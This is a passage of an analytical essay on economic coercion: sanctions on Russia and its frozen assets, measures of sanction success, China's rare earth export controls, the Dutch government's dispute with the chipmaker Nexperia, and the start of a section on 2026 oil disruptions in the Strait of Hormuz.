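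Until December 2025 EU members had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so Hungary alone could have released the money. On 12 December they used Article 122, an emergency clause in the EU treaties, to keep the assets frozen without regular renewal. A week later EU leaders decided to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027 and to borrow the money on the markets. The reparations loan had proved unworkable for the time being, mainly because of Belgium's resistance, according to IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025). Vladimir Putin said the EU had backed away because it would have faced serious repercussions, Reuters (2025) reported.

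The European Council (2025) said Ukraine would repay the €90 billion loan only after receiving reparations, and reserved the EU's right to use the frozen Russian assets for repayment. Until then, European taxpayers pay the interest, which at 3 percent is €2.7 billion a year. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia don't share in the cost.

Russia took the dispute to its own courts, and on 15 May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the Russian central bank 18.17 trillion roubles, about €200 billion. Euroclear replied that the ruling did not affect its operations and that the assets remained frozen (Meduza, 2026). It then sued the central bank in Brussels, arguing that only Belgian courts had jurisdiction (The Moscow Times, *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court*, 2026). Euroclear's last reported appeal in Moscow failed in October (RAPSI, *Суд отклонил кассационную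 жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд в пользу ЦБ*, 2026). Russia can enforce the ruling against whatever Euroclear has in Russia and may try to do so in friendly countries, but EU law blocks enforcement in Europe, where nearly all the money is.

Ukraine's needs have outgrown the loan. In November 2026 the Commission proposed borrowing another €45 billion on the markets. Shandra (2026), in *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, quotes the EU's ambassador to Ukraine, Katarína Mathernová, as saying that bringing the frozen assets into the talks on the EU's next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible". On 27 November an EU summit ended without agreement on the budget or the loan. Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, explains that 24 of the 27 countries could approve the loan, but all 27 had to approve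 the budget guarantee behind it. Germany had also refused to accept the long-term budget unless every member shared the cost. The leaders plan to try again in mid-December.

The freeze stops Russia from spending its assets, but the EU can't agree to spend them. The freeze is still useful in bargaining, because Russia would want the assets back in any settlement. This is also an argument against lending them out, and supporters of the reparations loan have not fully answered it.

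### How often sanctions succeed

Whether the sanctions on Russia have failed depends on what they were supposed to do, and researchers have argued for decades over the same problem in hundreds of other cases. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published the best-known count in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning state got the result it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two:

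success = result × contribution, if the product is 9 or more

A case must therefore score at least 3 on both. A complete victory to which sanctions contributed only a little scores 4 × 2 = 8 and counts as a failure. In the 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases (35 percent) counted as successes. In the 2007 edition, which covered 204 cases, the rate was 34 percent.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the American political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes. He counted a case as a success only if the target gave in to a significant part of the demands, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no more convincing reason for giving in. He left out disputes that were only about trade.

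| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Military force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target never gave in | 8 |
| Trade dispute | 6 |
| Too unclear to judge | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Pape's success rate was 5 out of 115, or about 4 percent. Most of the gap between his rate and Hufbauer's comes from how they treat cases in which a state used both sanctions and force. Accepting Pape's view of those 18 cases and Hufbauer's of the rest gives a rate of 22 out of 115, or 19 percent. Elliott replied that her team had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, while Pape asked whether they could achieve it alone. Her distinction is fair, and her question is more useful to a government that is also sending weapons, as Western governments are to Ukraine. Pape's count is still a good warning to any government that hopes sanctions will replace force.

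The Global Sanctions Data Base, which an international group of economists first published in 2020, is much larger. Its fourth release covers 1,547 sanctions between 1950 and 2023. The group judges success separately for each aim, mainly from official statements, and distinguishes full success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure and cases still under way. The group found that the success rate rose until about 1995 and has fallen since. Using official statements makes it possible to count many cases, but it may overstate success because governments like to announce that their policies have worked.

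The success rate of sanctions depends on how unfinished cases and partial successes are counted. Suppose that out of 100 sanctions, 30 have at least partly succeeded, 30 have failed and 40 continue. The success rate is 30 percent of all cases but 50 percent of finished ones. If only 10 of the 30 were full successes, counting only those gives 10 percent of all cases. These counts also miss some cases in which a threat alone was enough. Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, has argued that economic pressure works best through such threats, so lists of imposed sanctions make it look weaker than it is.

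The success of sanctions also depends on their aim. In Hufbauer's 2007 edition, sanctions succeeded in 51 percent of cases when the sanctioning state wanted a modest change of policy, but in only 4 of 19 cases when it wanted to stop a military campaign. On his scale, the sanctions on Russia have so far failed. Russia has not withdrawn, so the result scores 1, and multiplying that by even the highest score for the sanctions' contribution would give only 4.

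The sanctions have partly worked if their aim is to reduce what Russia can spend on the war. Russia has lost the use of about $300 billion, roughly half its pre-war reserves, sells its oil at a discount and pays far more for the technology it imports. The political scientist David Baldwin argued that governments should compare sanctions with their other options, including the costs of each. Western governments had ruled out sending their own armies to Ukraine, so they could either send weapons alone or impose sanctions as well. Sanctions cost them far less than a war with Russia would have, and Russia would probably have fought harder with the money it lost.

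## China's controls on rare earths, 2010 to 2026

Russia could replace much of what Western governments stopped selling it, mostly by buying from China, but manufacturers that lose their supply of Chinese rare earths have far fewer alternative suppliers. Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, which are used in strong permanent magnets, account for nearly all of their market value. An ordinary car contains a few hundred grams of these magnets, and the motor of an electric car needs 2 to 4 kilograms. In 2025 and 2026 China used its position in this small trade to win concessions from the United States and pressure Japan.

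### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, and China has only about half of the world's known reserves. Miners crush and concentrate the ore, then a chemical plant dissolves the concentrate and removes impurities, which leaves a mixture of rare earths in solution. A refinery separates them by mixing the solution with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbours, and repeats this through dozens or even hundreds of stages until it has a pure oxide of each. Other plants turn the oxides into metal, alloy the metal with iron and boron, grind the alloy to powder, and press and heat the powder into a solid magnet. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnet strong at high temperatures, such as those in a car motor or a missile.

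The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich energy-importing countries, reports in *Rare Earth Elements* (2026) that in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the four magnet metals, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets used in cars and wind turbines. In 2005 China made about half of those magnets, and Japan made most of the rest.

Refining matters more than ore because a country with a mine but no refinery still depends on China. MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California, sent ore to China until 2025. A country with a refinery also depends on China if the refinery's customers are Chinese magnet makers. The later stages are hard to copy because equipment for making the metals, alloys and magnets can cost 5 to 12 times as much outside China, according to the IEA, and China restricts exports of its own processing technology.

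China's position in the rare earth supply chain is weakest in mining. Myanmar produced over 40 percent of the world's dysprosium and terbium ore in 2024. That October the Kachin Independence Army, an ethnic armed group, seized important mines near the Chinese border, and it later put a 20 percent levy on exports. Exports in March 2025 were 89 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Sanderson's *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI. China closed border gates in response, and trade recovered during talks with the group.

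### The dispute with Japan in 2010

In September 2010 Japan's coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after it collided with Japanese patrol vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China also claims. Japan intended to deal with him under its own law. Later that month, Japanese traders reported that shipments of rare earths from China had stopped, and Japanese prosecutors soon released the captain.

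China denied ordering an embargo, and the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later found no uniform drop in rare earth imports across Japanese ports. China had also suspended high-level talks and detained four Japanese employees of a construction company. It is therefore hard to know how much rare earths contributed to Japan's decision.

China's export quotas, which applied to all buyers, did more lasting damage. Some prices rose as much as tenfold. The United States, the EU and Japan won a case against the quotas at the World Trade Organization in 2014, and China dropped them in 2015. By then prices had fallen back, and Molycorp, which had reopened the Mountain Pass mine, went bankrupt that year.

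### Licences, then rules for foreign products

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced his tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covered magnets containing them. Officials approved licences slowly, and in May China exported about three-quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, Suzuki stopped building its Swift model in Japan, and some European suppliers shut production lines.

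China then granted more licences, and magnet exports recovered. Sanderson found that the controls did little to reduce magnet exports over the full year, but that exports of heavy rare earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. China was still selling finished magnets but supplying less of the material that foreign competitors needed to make their own.

Sanderson also suggests a domestic motive, since China had just lost much of its ore from Myanmar and may have wanted to keep scarce elements at home. This motive could help explain which elements China chose to control. Retaliation for the tariffs better explains the timing, although China had completed the legal framework for such controls months earlier.

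On 9 October 2025 China added five more elements to its controls and announced rules for goods made abroad. From December, foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to sell parts containing Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1 percent of the item's value (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*). A Korean factory selling a $500 motor to a German customer would need Beijing's permission if the motor contained 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, even if the motor never entered China. The American controls on chips for Russia similarly covered goods made abroad.

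The rules disrupted trade before they took effect. According to Project Blue, a research firm, magnet exporters delayed shipments because they didn't know which licences they needed. Carmakers were also short of chips from the Dutch company Nexperia that autumn, so not all their problems came from rare earths.

### What Washington gave in return

China had already used its control of rare earths to win concessions on chips that summer. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May 2025, then lifted the restrictions in July as part of a deal under which China would approve rare-earth exports. The United States also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said publicly that this was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets. His statement is good evidence of an exchange, although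 Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales.

Trump and Xi Jinping made a larger bargain in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, as Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reported. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule, issued in late September, had extended American export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on a restricted list. Without the rule, a listed Chinese chipmaker that could not buy American equipment might still obtain it through a subsidiary. Washington also dropped a threatened 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and extended a pause on other tariffs, Fortune (2025) reported.

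On export controls, both governments mainly gave up measures that were about a month old. The United States kept its existing limits on advanced chips, and China kept the April licences. But China got the United States to leave open a gap in its controls that the Affiliates Rule would have closed. *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, points out that China delayed its rules instead of cancelling them, so it could use them again.

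The dispute resumed in June 2026, when the US Defense Department added 80 Chinese companies and 188 affiliates to its list of firms with alleged military links. On 22 June China banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American entities. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the effect on Chinese magnet exports as negligible. But the ten include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are both building magnet factories. They could lose access to Chinese materials and equipment, which could slow American efforts to replace Chinese supplies.

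On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension of the October rules was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), published in The National that day, reported that China and the United States had formally extended their trade truce before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. The April licences remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Because the extension lasts only two months, a manufacturer that orders magnets six months ahead can't know whether its products will need a Chinese licence when it sells them.

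### Why a cheap input gives large leverage

The world market for rare earths is worth about $6.4 billion a year. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October rules would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, about a thousand times as much. This estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that China would grant no licences and that manufacturers could not sell the affected products at all. It also counts the full price of each car or aircraft, most of which pays for things other than rare earths.

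The real loss depends on how easily manufacturers can replace the magnets. Suppose an electric car contains three kilograms of magnets at $60 a kilogram. That is $180, or 0.5 percent of the cost of a $36,000 car. If the carmaker can substitute other inputs easily, a standard formula for its output is:

output = magnets^0.005 × other inputs^0.995

Both inputs start at 1. If the supply of magnets halves and nothing else changes, output falls to 0.5^0.005 = 0.9965, or by about 0.35 percent. If every car needs its full set of magnets and no substitute exists, the carmaker can build only half as many cars.

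Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how far firms change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. At *σ* = 0.1, if magnets become 10 percent more expensive relative to other inputs, the firm uses only about 1 percent fewer of them relative to those inputs. With magnet supply at half its normal level, the general formula is:

output = [0.005 × 0.5^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.995]^(σ/(σ−1))

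| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output when magnet supply halves |
|---|---|
| 1 (easy substitution) | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0 (no substitution) | 50% |

The loss stays small until substitution is very hard, and then rises steeply. An assembly line that has run out of magnets is near the bottom of the table, because a carmaker must redesign and test a motor before it can use a different magnet. But most factories have some stock. In May 2025, most carmakers kept working although China's magnet exports had fallen by three-quarters, and the others stopped for days or weeks.

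A whole economy has more room to adjust than a single factory. Scarce magnets can go to the most valuable uses, while makers of speakers and small motors switch to ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths but are only about a tenth as strong. Substitution also gets easier with time. Within months of the April controls, magnet makers began replacing dysprosium and terbium with holmium or gadolinium, and China then included holmium in its October list. Over longer periods, engineers can design motors that need fewer rare earths or none. China's leverage is therefore greatest after stocks run out and before new designs are ready, a period that may last only months. That was long enough to put pressure on governments in 2025, because they had to respond while factories were closing.

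The low price of rare earths also makes them cheap to stockpile. The IEA estimates that all countries outside China could together buy a year's worth of their at-risk imports for just over $2.5 billion and hold them for about $200 million a year. Choosing what to store is difficult because magnet customers need particular shapes and grades, and a country without magnet factories can't use a stock of oxide unless another country will process it.

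### What Japan achieved in fifteen years

Japan began to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths soon after the 2010 dispute. In 2011 a state agency, JOGMEC, and the trading company Sojitz agreed to buy rare earths from Lynas, an Australian company with a refinery in Malaysia, and they have financed it since. The government also supported companies that redesigned motors to use less of the materials. China's share of Japan's rare earth supply fell from 90 percent in 2010 to 58 percent in 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the IEA finds that Japan's total demand is nearly 30 percent below its 2010 level. Together, these figures imply that Japan now uses less than half as much rare earth material from China as it did in 2010.

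Progress was much slower on the heavy rare earths that China now controls most tightly. *Japan's Sojitz begins importing heavy rare earths from Australia* describes the first deliveries from Lynas, 14 years after the original deal. Under a revised agreement that runs to 2038, Lynas reserves 75 percent of its heavy rare earth output for Japan. Laneford reports that, in return, the Japanese buyers guarantee a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for light magnet metals.

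In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, and in January 2026 China tightened its controls on dual-use exports to Japan. China's rare earth exports to Japan were 88 percent lower in March than a year before and 82 percent lower in April, according to an analysis by the newspaper Nikkei that Dai (2026) describes in *China's Rare Earth Exports Stall, Japan Scrambles for Alternatives*. These events weaken the suggestion in the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023) that diversification had arguably protected Japan from another embargo.

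Japan's diversification did not deter China, but it probably made the pressure easier for Japan to resist. Takaichi refused to withdraw her remark, whereas in 2010 Japan released the captain within weeks. Strong support at home may explain her refusal just as well.

### How soon other buyers could leave

The United States and Europe started later. Industrial Info (2026) reported that Trump has announced a $12 billion public-private plan to stockpile critical minerals, and according to the Lowy Institute, the US government plans to invest more than $500 million in the Brazilian state of Goiás. The EU has said it will mobilise €3 billion for critical raw materials. The IEA estimates that meeting rare earth demand outside China from non-Chinese sources would take about $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refining. The announced sums total about a quarter of that, but most of the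 money is for stockpiles, and much of it is for minerals other than rare earths.

Private investors hesitate partly because China can lower the price. Sanderson describes how larger Chinese production quotas in 2023 and 2024 helped push prices down and made foreign projects less profitable. The US Defense Department has therefore guaranteed MP Materials $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium. If the market price were $70 and the company sold 5,000 tonnes in a year, the government would owe it $200 million. When the price rises above the guarantee, as it did in February 2026, the government pays nothing.

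Demand outside China for magnet metals should be about 60,000 tonnes a year by 2035, 50% more than today. The table compares that demand with the IEA's estimates of supply from outside China and Myanmar.

| Stage | Share of 2035 demand met by existing sites and their expansions | Share met if every announced project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | About 50% | Over 80% |
| Refining | About 25% | Under 67% |
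| Magnets | Under 20% | About 30% |

Even if every project succeeds, manufacturers outside China will still need Chinese factories for most of their magnets, and more mines alone would do little to change this.

Critics of China's policy argue that each time China restricts exports, it gives buyers a reason to depend on it less. The political scientist Eugene Gholz argued in 2014 that China's leverage from the 2010 crisis had already faded, because high prices had encouraged new mines, smuggling and designs that used smaller amounts of rare earths. Sanderson likewise finds that the recent controls have accelerated a shift away from Chinese supplies. Buyers now pay a premium for magnets made outside China, and new magnet factories opened in the United States and Estonia in 2025.

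The argument is right about the direction, but moving away from Chinese suppliers takes longer than it implies. After 2010, other countries opened mines and China's share of mining fell, but its share of refining and magnet production rose because Chinese products were cheap again and most buyers outside Japan saw little reason to pay more. Governments are now offering price guarantees and subsidies that were mostly missing then, so this attempt may go further. New mines take about eight years on average to open, and the governments funding them will probably face several more Chinese licensing decisions before the mines produce anything.

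## The Dutch government and the chipmaker Nexperia

In the autumn of 2025, carmakers that had struggled to get Chinese magnets began to run out of some of the cheapest chips in their cars. The chips came from Nexperia, which is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The Dutch government believed that Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and it used an emergency law to stop him. Four days later, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants.

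Nexperia, once part of the Dutch electronics group Philips, makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts that switch currents or protect circuits. It ships more than 110 billion of them a year, and its 2024 revenue was $2.06 billion, so the average part costs about 2 cents. If a car contains 500, they cost the carmaker about $10. But as with magnets, the carmaker can't finish the car without them or quickly switch to another company's parts.

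Plants in Hamburg and Manchester make Nexperia's wafers, the silicon discs that each hold thousands of chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut up the wafers and package and test the chips. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of shipments left from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to the head of Nexperia's Chinese unit in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Neither stage is any use without the other:

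finished chips = wafers or packaging capacity, whichever is smaller

Wingtech spent more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) to buy Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. Western governments became wary of Nexperia. Britain forced it to sell a chip plant in Newport, and Germany excluded it from subsidies. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that face export restrictions. The Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 extended those restrictions to Nexperia after a 60-day grace period (Nexperia, *Update on company developments*, 2025).

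### The order, the court case and the export ban

On 18 September 2025 the Dutch economics ministry received the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and patents to a foreign company that he largely owned. Zhang also controlled Wingtech. According to the ministry, he planned to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites once he had moved enough.

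The economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order on 30 September under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had invoked it before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that threatened Nexperia's production or know-how in Europe for up to a year. It did not take Wingtech's shares or dismiss anyone, and Karremans objected to reports that the state had taken control of the company.

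The next day three Nexperia executives went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies. The chamber provisionally suspended Zhang on 2 October. On 7 October, after a hearing, it confirmed the suspension, appointed a director with a deciding vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech still owned those shares but could no longer vote with them.

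| Measure | Who decided | What it did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 30 September 2025 | Dutch economics minister | Let him block or reverse company decisions | Suspended since 19 November 2025 |
| Court measures of 2 and 7 October 2025 | Enterprise Chamber | Removed Zhang and nearly all of Wingtech's votes | In force, with additions |
| Export ban of 4 October 2025 | China's commerce ministry | Stopped chips from leaving Nexperia's Chinese plants | Civilian chips exempt since November 2025 |

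In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government called the court case "completely separate" from the order. The two have different legal grounds, and the executives started the case. But in written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Oualhadj and Karremans, 2025), Karremans said that the state had supported the executives' requests, partly because Zhang's suspension would make the order more effective.

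News reports give different dates for China's ban because it became public in stages. Nexperia announced it on 9 October, according to TrendForce's *Dutch Government Seizes Control of Chinese-Owned Nexperia Over Alleged Technology Leak Risks* (2025), and most newspapers reported it on 14 October, after the Dutch order had become public. According to the official timeline in Karremans (2025), *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, Chinese officials told the Dutch at a meeting on Saturday 4 October that the ban took effect that day. China therefore acted three days before the court put the shares under an administrator and eight days before the public knew about the order, so it was not reacting to either. Karremans accepts that his order led to the ban.

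### Carmakers and the missing wafers

Karremans had designed the order to let ordinary production and exports continue everywhere, but he had no authority over Chinese customs. Dongguan was a chokepoint for customers outside China. If Nexperia normally packages 70 of every 100 chips there, the export ban left these customers with 30. Honda stopped a car plant in Mexico at the end of October, and other manufacturers used up their stocks or paid high prices to traders.

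In late October Nexperia's head office stopped sending wafers to its Dongguan plant, saying that the Chinese unit had broken its payment terms. The unit denied this and said that head office owed it more than 1 billion yuan ($140 million), China Daily reported. The Dongguan plant could package chips only until its wafers ran out, while the European plants were making more wafers than Nexperia could package elsewhere. The minister's order was still in force, but he let the halt stand.

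On 1 November the United States announced that China would allow exports of Nexperia's chips again, as part of the Busan deal that also suspended the Affiliates Rule. Eight days later China exempted chips for civilian use from its export curbs, and Volkswagen received its first deliveries, according to TechInformed's *China eases Nexperia chip export curbs for civilian use*. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. He explained in a letter to parliament that day that China now seemed to be granting export permits and that a suspension would help the talks (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He relied on the court's measures to restrain Wingtech, and he still required Nexperia to report any transfer of equipment or know-how between its sites.

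The minister, Karremans, gave in to China's pressure within seven weeks, but he had no power to withdraw the court's ruling. China's commerce ministry has since called that ruling a key obstacle to a settlement.

The supply chain remained disrupted after the ban ended. By late November all three governments had suspended or relaxed their measures, but head office still sent no wafers to Dongguan. Karremans had told parliament that his order worked through head office's authority over its subsidiaries, but the Chinese unit no longer followed head office's instructions.

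### Courts in two countries

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, it did so because it found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. It also saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy in expectation of sanctions without consulting colleagues, and had restricted the powers of European managers. In June the advocate-general, who advises the Dutch Supreme Court, concluded that the Chamber had intervened on correct legal grounds.

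In January Wingtech began pursuing arbitration against the Netherlands under an investment treaty, seeking up to $8 billion, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. In May it sued Nexperia and three of its managers for 8 billion yuan in a Dongguan court. At the end of August it announced that the court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) replied that these companies had been outside its control since October 2025 and played no part in its operations. The freeze therefore did little to disrupt Nexperia's daily business, but made it harder to recover or sell the subsidiaries.

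On 2 November 2026, courts in China and the Netherlands ruled on the same patents and assets. The Dongguan court barred Nexperia's side from selling shares or certain intellectual property. A court in The Hague barred the Chinese unit from using a Chinese judgment inside the EU to limit Nexperia's patent rights. Nexperia also sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese unit in the Netherlands for $2 billion, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reported. Nexperia accuses them of running the Chinese business outside the group's rules, a claim Wingtech rejects.

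On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days. In one claim, Wingtech demanded all the shares in Nexperia free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. According to Wingtech's stock-exchange filings, as described in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), most of the order's requirements carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million for each requirement and €300 million in all. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. A Dutch court could probably collect the fines anyway, because Wingtech's shares in Nexperia are in the Netherlands.

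### Security measure or expropriation

Karremans told parliament that he had issued the order without consulting any other country and had not aimed it at China. The timeline partly supports him. He received the reports about Zhang on 18 September and decided in principle on the 25th, before the United States published the Affiliates Rule. But records from the court case show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to win an exemption from such restrictions. The government has also said it worked "from day one" to secure an exemption. American pressure probably made Zhang's position a problem for the Dutch, and his own conduct then made that problem urgent.

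The evidence against Zhang is substantial but incomplete. In October 2025 the judges cited orders worth up to $200 million from a Shanghai wafer maker he controlled, when Nexperia needed only $70 to 80 million of its wafers. That supports the charge that he was diverting the company's money, but it doesn't establish Karremans's larger claim that European production would soon have disappeared without the government's order. Much of the government's evidence is confidential. The Enterprise Chamber has so far found reasons to doubt Nexperia's management, which requires less proof than a finding of mismanagement. The investigators' report could settle more of this, but the court doesn't normally publish such reports.

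Wingtech calls the Dutch measures an expropriation driven by discrimination against Chinese investors. The court answers that the shares still belong to a Wingtech subsidiary and that the transfer is temporary. That answer was good in October 2025 but is weaker after more than a year, now that the court-appointed officials are asking investors whether they would buy a minority or even a majority stake. According to Wingtech, the officials' preferred plan would leave it with the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in everything else. The officials say they have decided nothing and are not preparing to sell a majority stake.

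They also argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries. The Affiliates Rule depends on who owns a company, regardless of who votes its shares, so the court's measures do not protect Nexperia if the United States enforces the rule again. Selling more than half of the company to outsiders would protect it.

China's commerce ministry blames the Dutch for the disruption to chip supplies, including the halt in wafers (MLex's *China warns Netherlands over Nexperia dispute, blames Dutch govt for chip disruption*, 2025). This is hard to accept for October 2025, because wafers were still arriving for most of the month and China's own ban kept the finished chips from customers. The ministry has a better case for the period after it granted exemptions, when the lack of European wafers held back production in Dongguan. Even then, the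 Chinese unit shared the blame, since it had stopped answering to its parent company.

Dutch politicians have criticised the way Karremans intervened more than his aim. A member of the Volt party told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that an intervention had been necessary but that Karremans had handled it messily. In response to such criticism, Karremans said he had expected the intervention to be sensitive and had weighed several scenarios beforehand. If so, he either underestimated how quickly China would act or accepted the risk without warning the carmakers, who had no chance to build up stocks.

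### A divided company

The Netherlands kept its legal authority over Nexperia's head office, and with it the patents, the research staff and the wafer plants in Germany and Britain. But the government's influence now rests largely on the Enterprise Chamber, a court that protects the company's interests. Karremans told parliament that those interests need not match the public interest. If the court ends its measures, the government may need a new order to stop production from leaving, and China could respond with a new ban.

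Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries that it still owned. A parent company includes a subsidiary's results in its accounts only while it controls the subsidiary, so Nexperia removed the five from its accounts as of 1 October 2025. It recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

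The rest of Nexperia has recovered better than the loss of its Dongguan plant would suggest. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports revenue of $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, about a quarter below the company's 2024 average. Losing 70 percent of its sales would have left about $155 million. Nexperia has added packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers. Higher prices may also have helped, and the Dongguan plant may have shipped many of the cheapest parts.

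The Chinese unit has meanwhile found Chinese partners that make 12-inch wafers, which hold 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as 8-inch wafers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the unit's chief announced "mass production" at a launch in August. A month later, the unit told Yicai Global that its July and August output was "risk production", the trial stage before a chipmaker has fully proved its process. It expects to make its three main product lines entirely in China by the end of 2026.

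This undermines Karremans's argument for acting. He told parliament that Europe was safest while each side needed the other, with Europe supplying wafers and Asia packaging them. Without the order, he argued, Europe would have depended on China with nothing to offer in return. The order may have saved the European half, but the dispute gave each side a reason to replace the other. Once Dongguan no longer needs European wafers, Europe can't use them to discourage another export ban. China's leverage over Nexperia also shrinks as packaging lines open in Malaysia.

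Wingtech has lost control of most of what it bought. It reported a net loss of 8.7 billion yuan for 2025, and by mid-November 2026 its shares had fallen more than 70 percent since the start of the year. Its revenue fell by 58 percent in 2025, or about 43 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* attributes this to the loss of Nexperia, but that can explain only a small part of the drop, because Nexperia's sales come to only about 15 billion yuan in a full year. Wingtech was also selling its device-assembly business to another Chinese company, Luxshare.

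## The Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and what importing states could do

Nexperia had months to add packaging lines after it lost its Dongguan plant. Oil importers had far less time when oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed in 2026. The strait, a narrow passage between Iran and Oman, had carried about 20 million barrels a day, a fifth of the oil the world consumes. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded partly by attacking and threatening ships. Flows averaged only 2.7 million barrels a day from March to May, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). Importing governments wanted enough fuel at a price their citizens could pay, but their legal powers covered only their own fuel markets and not the strait.

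### Why ships stopped

Iran's threats stopped ships it had never attacked, so it did not need to sink many. A large tanker carries about two million barrels, so at $100 a barrel the cargo and a $120 million ship are together worth $320 million. If each trip carries a 1 percent chance of total loss, the expected loss is $3.2 million, or $1.60 a barrel, which buyers would gladly pay in a shortage. But in March nobody knew whether the chance was 1 percent or 20. Insurers can cancel war cover at a few days' notice, and they feared many claims at once from ships crowded into the same waters. An owner who sails without cover usually breaches the ship's mortgage, and crews can refuse to enter a war zone.

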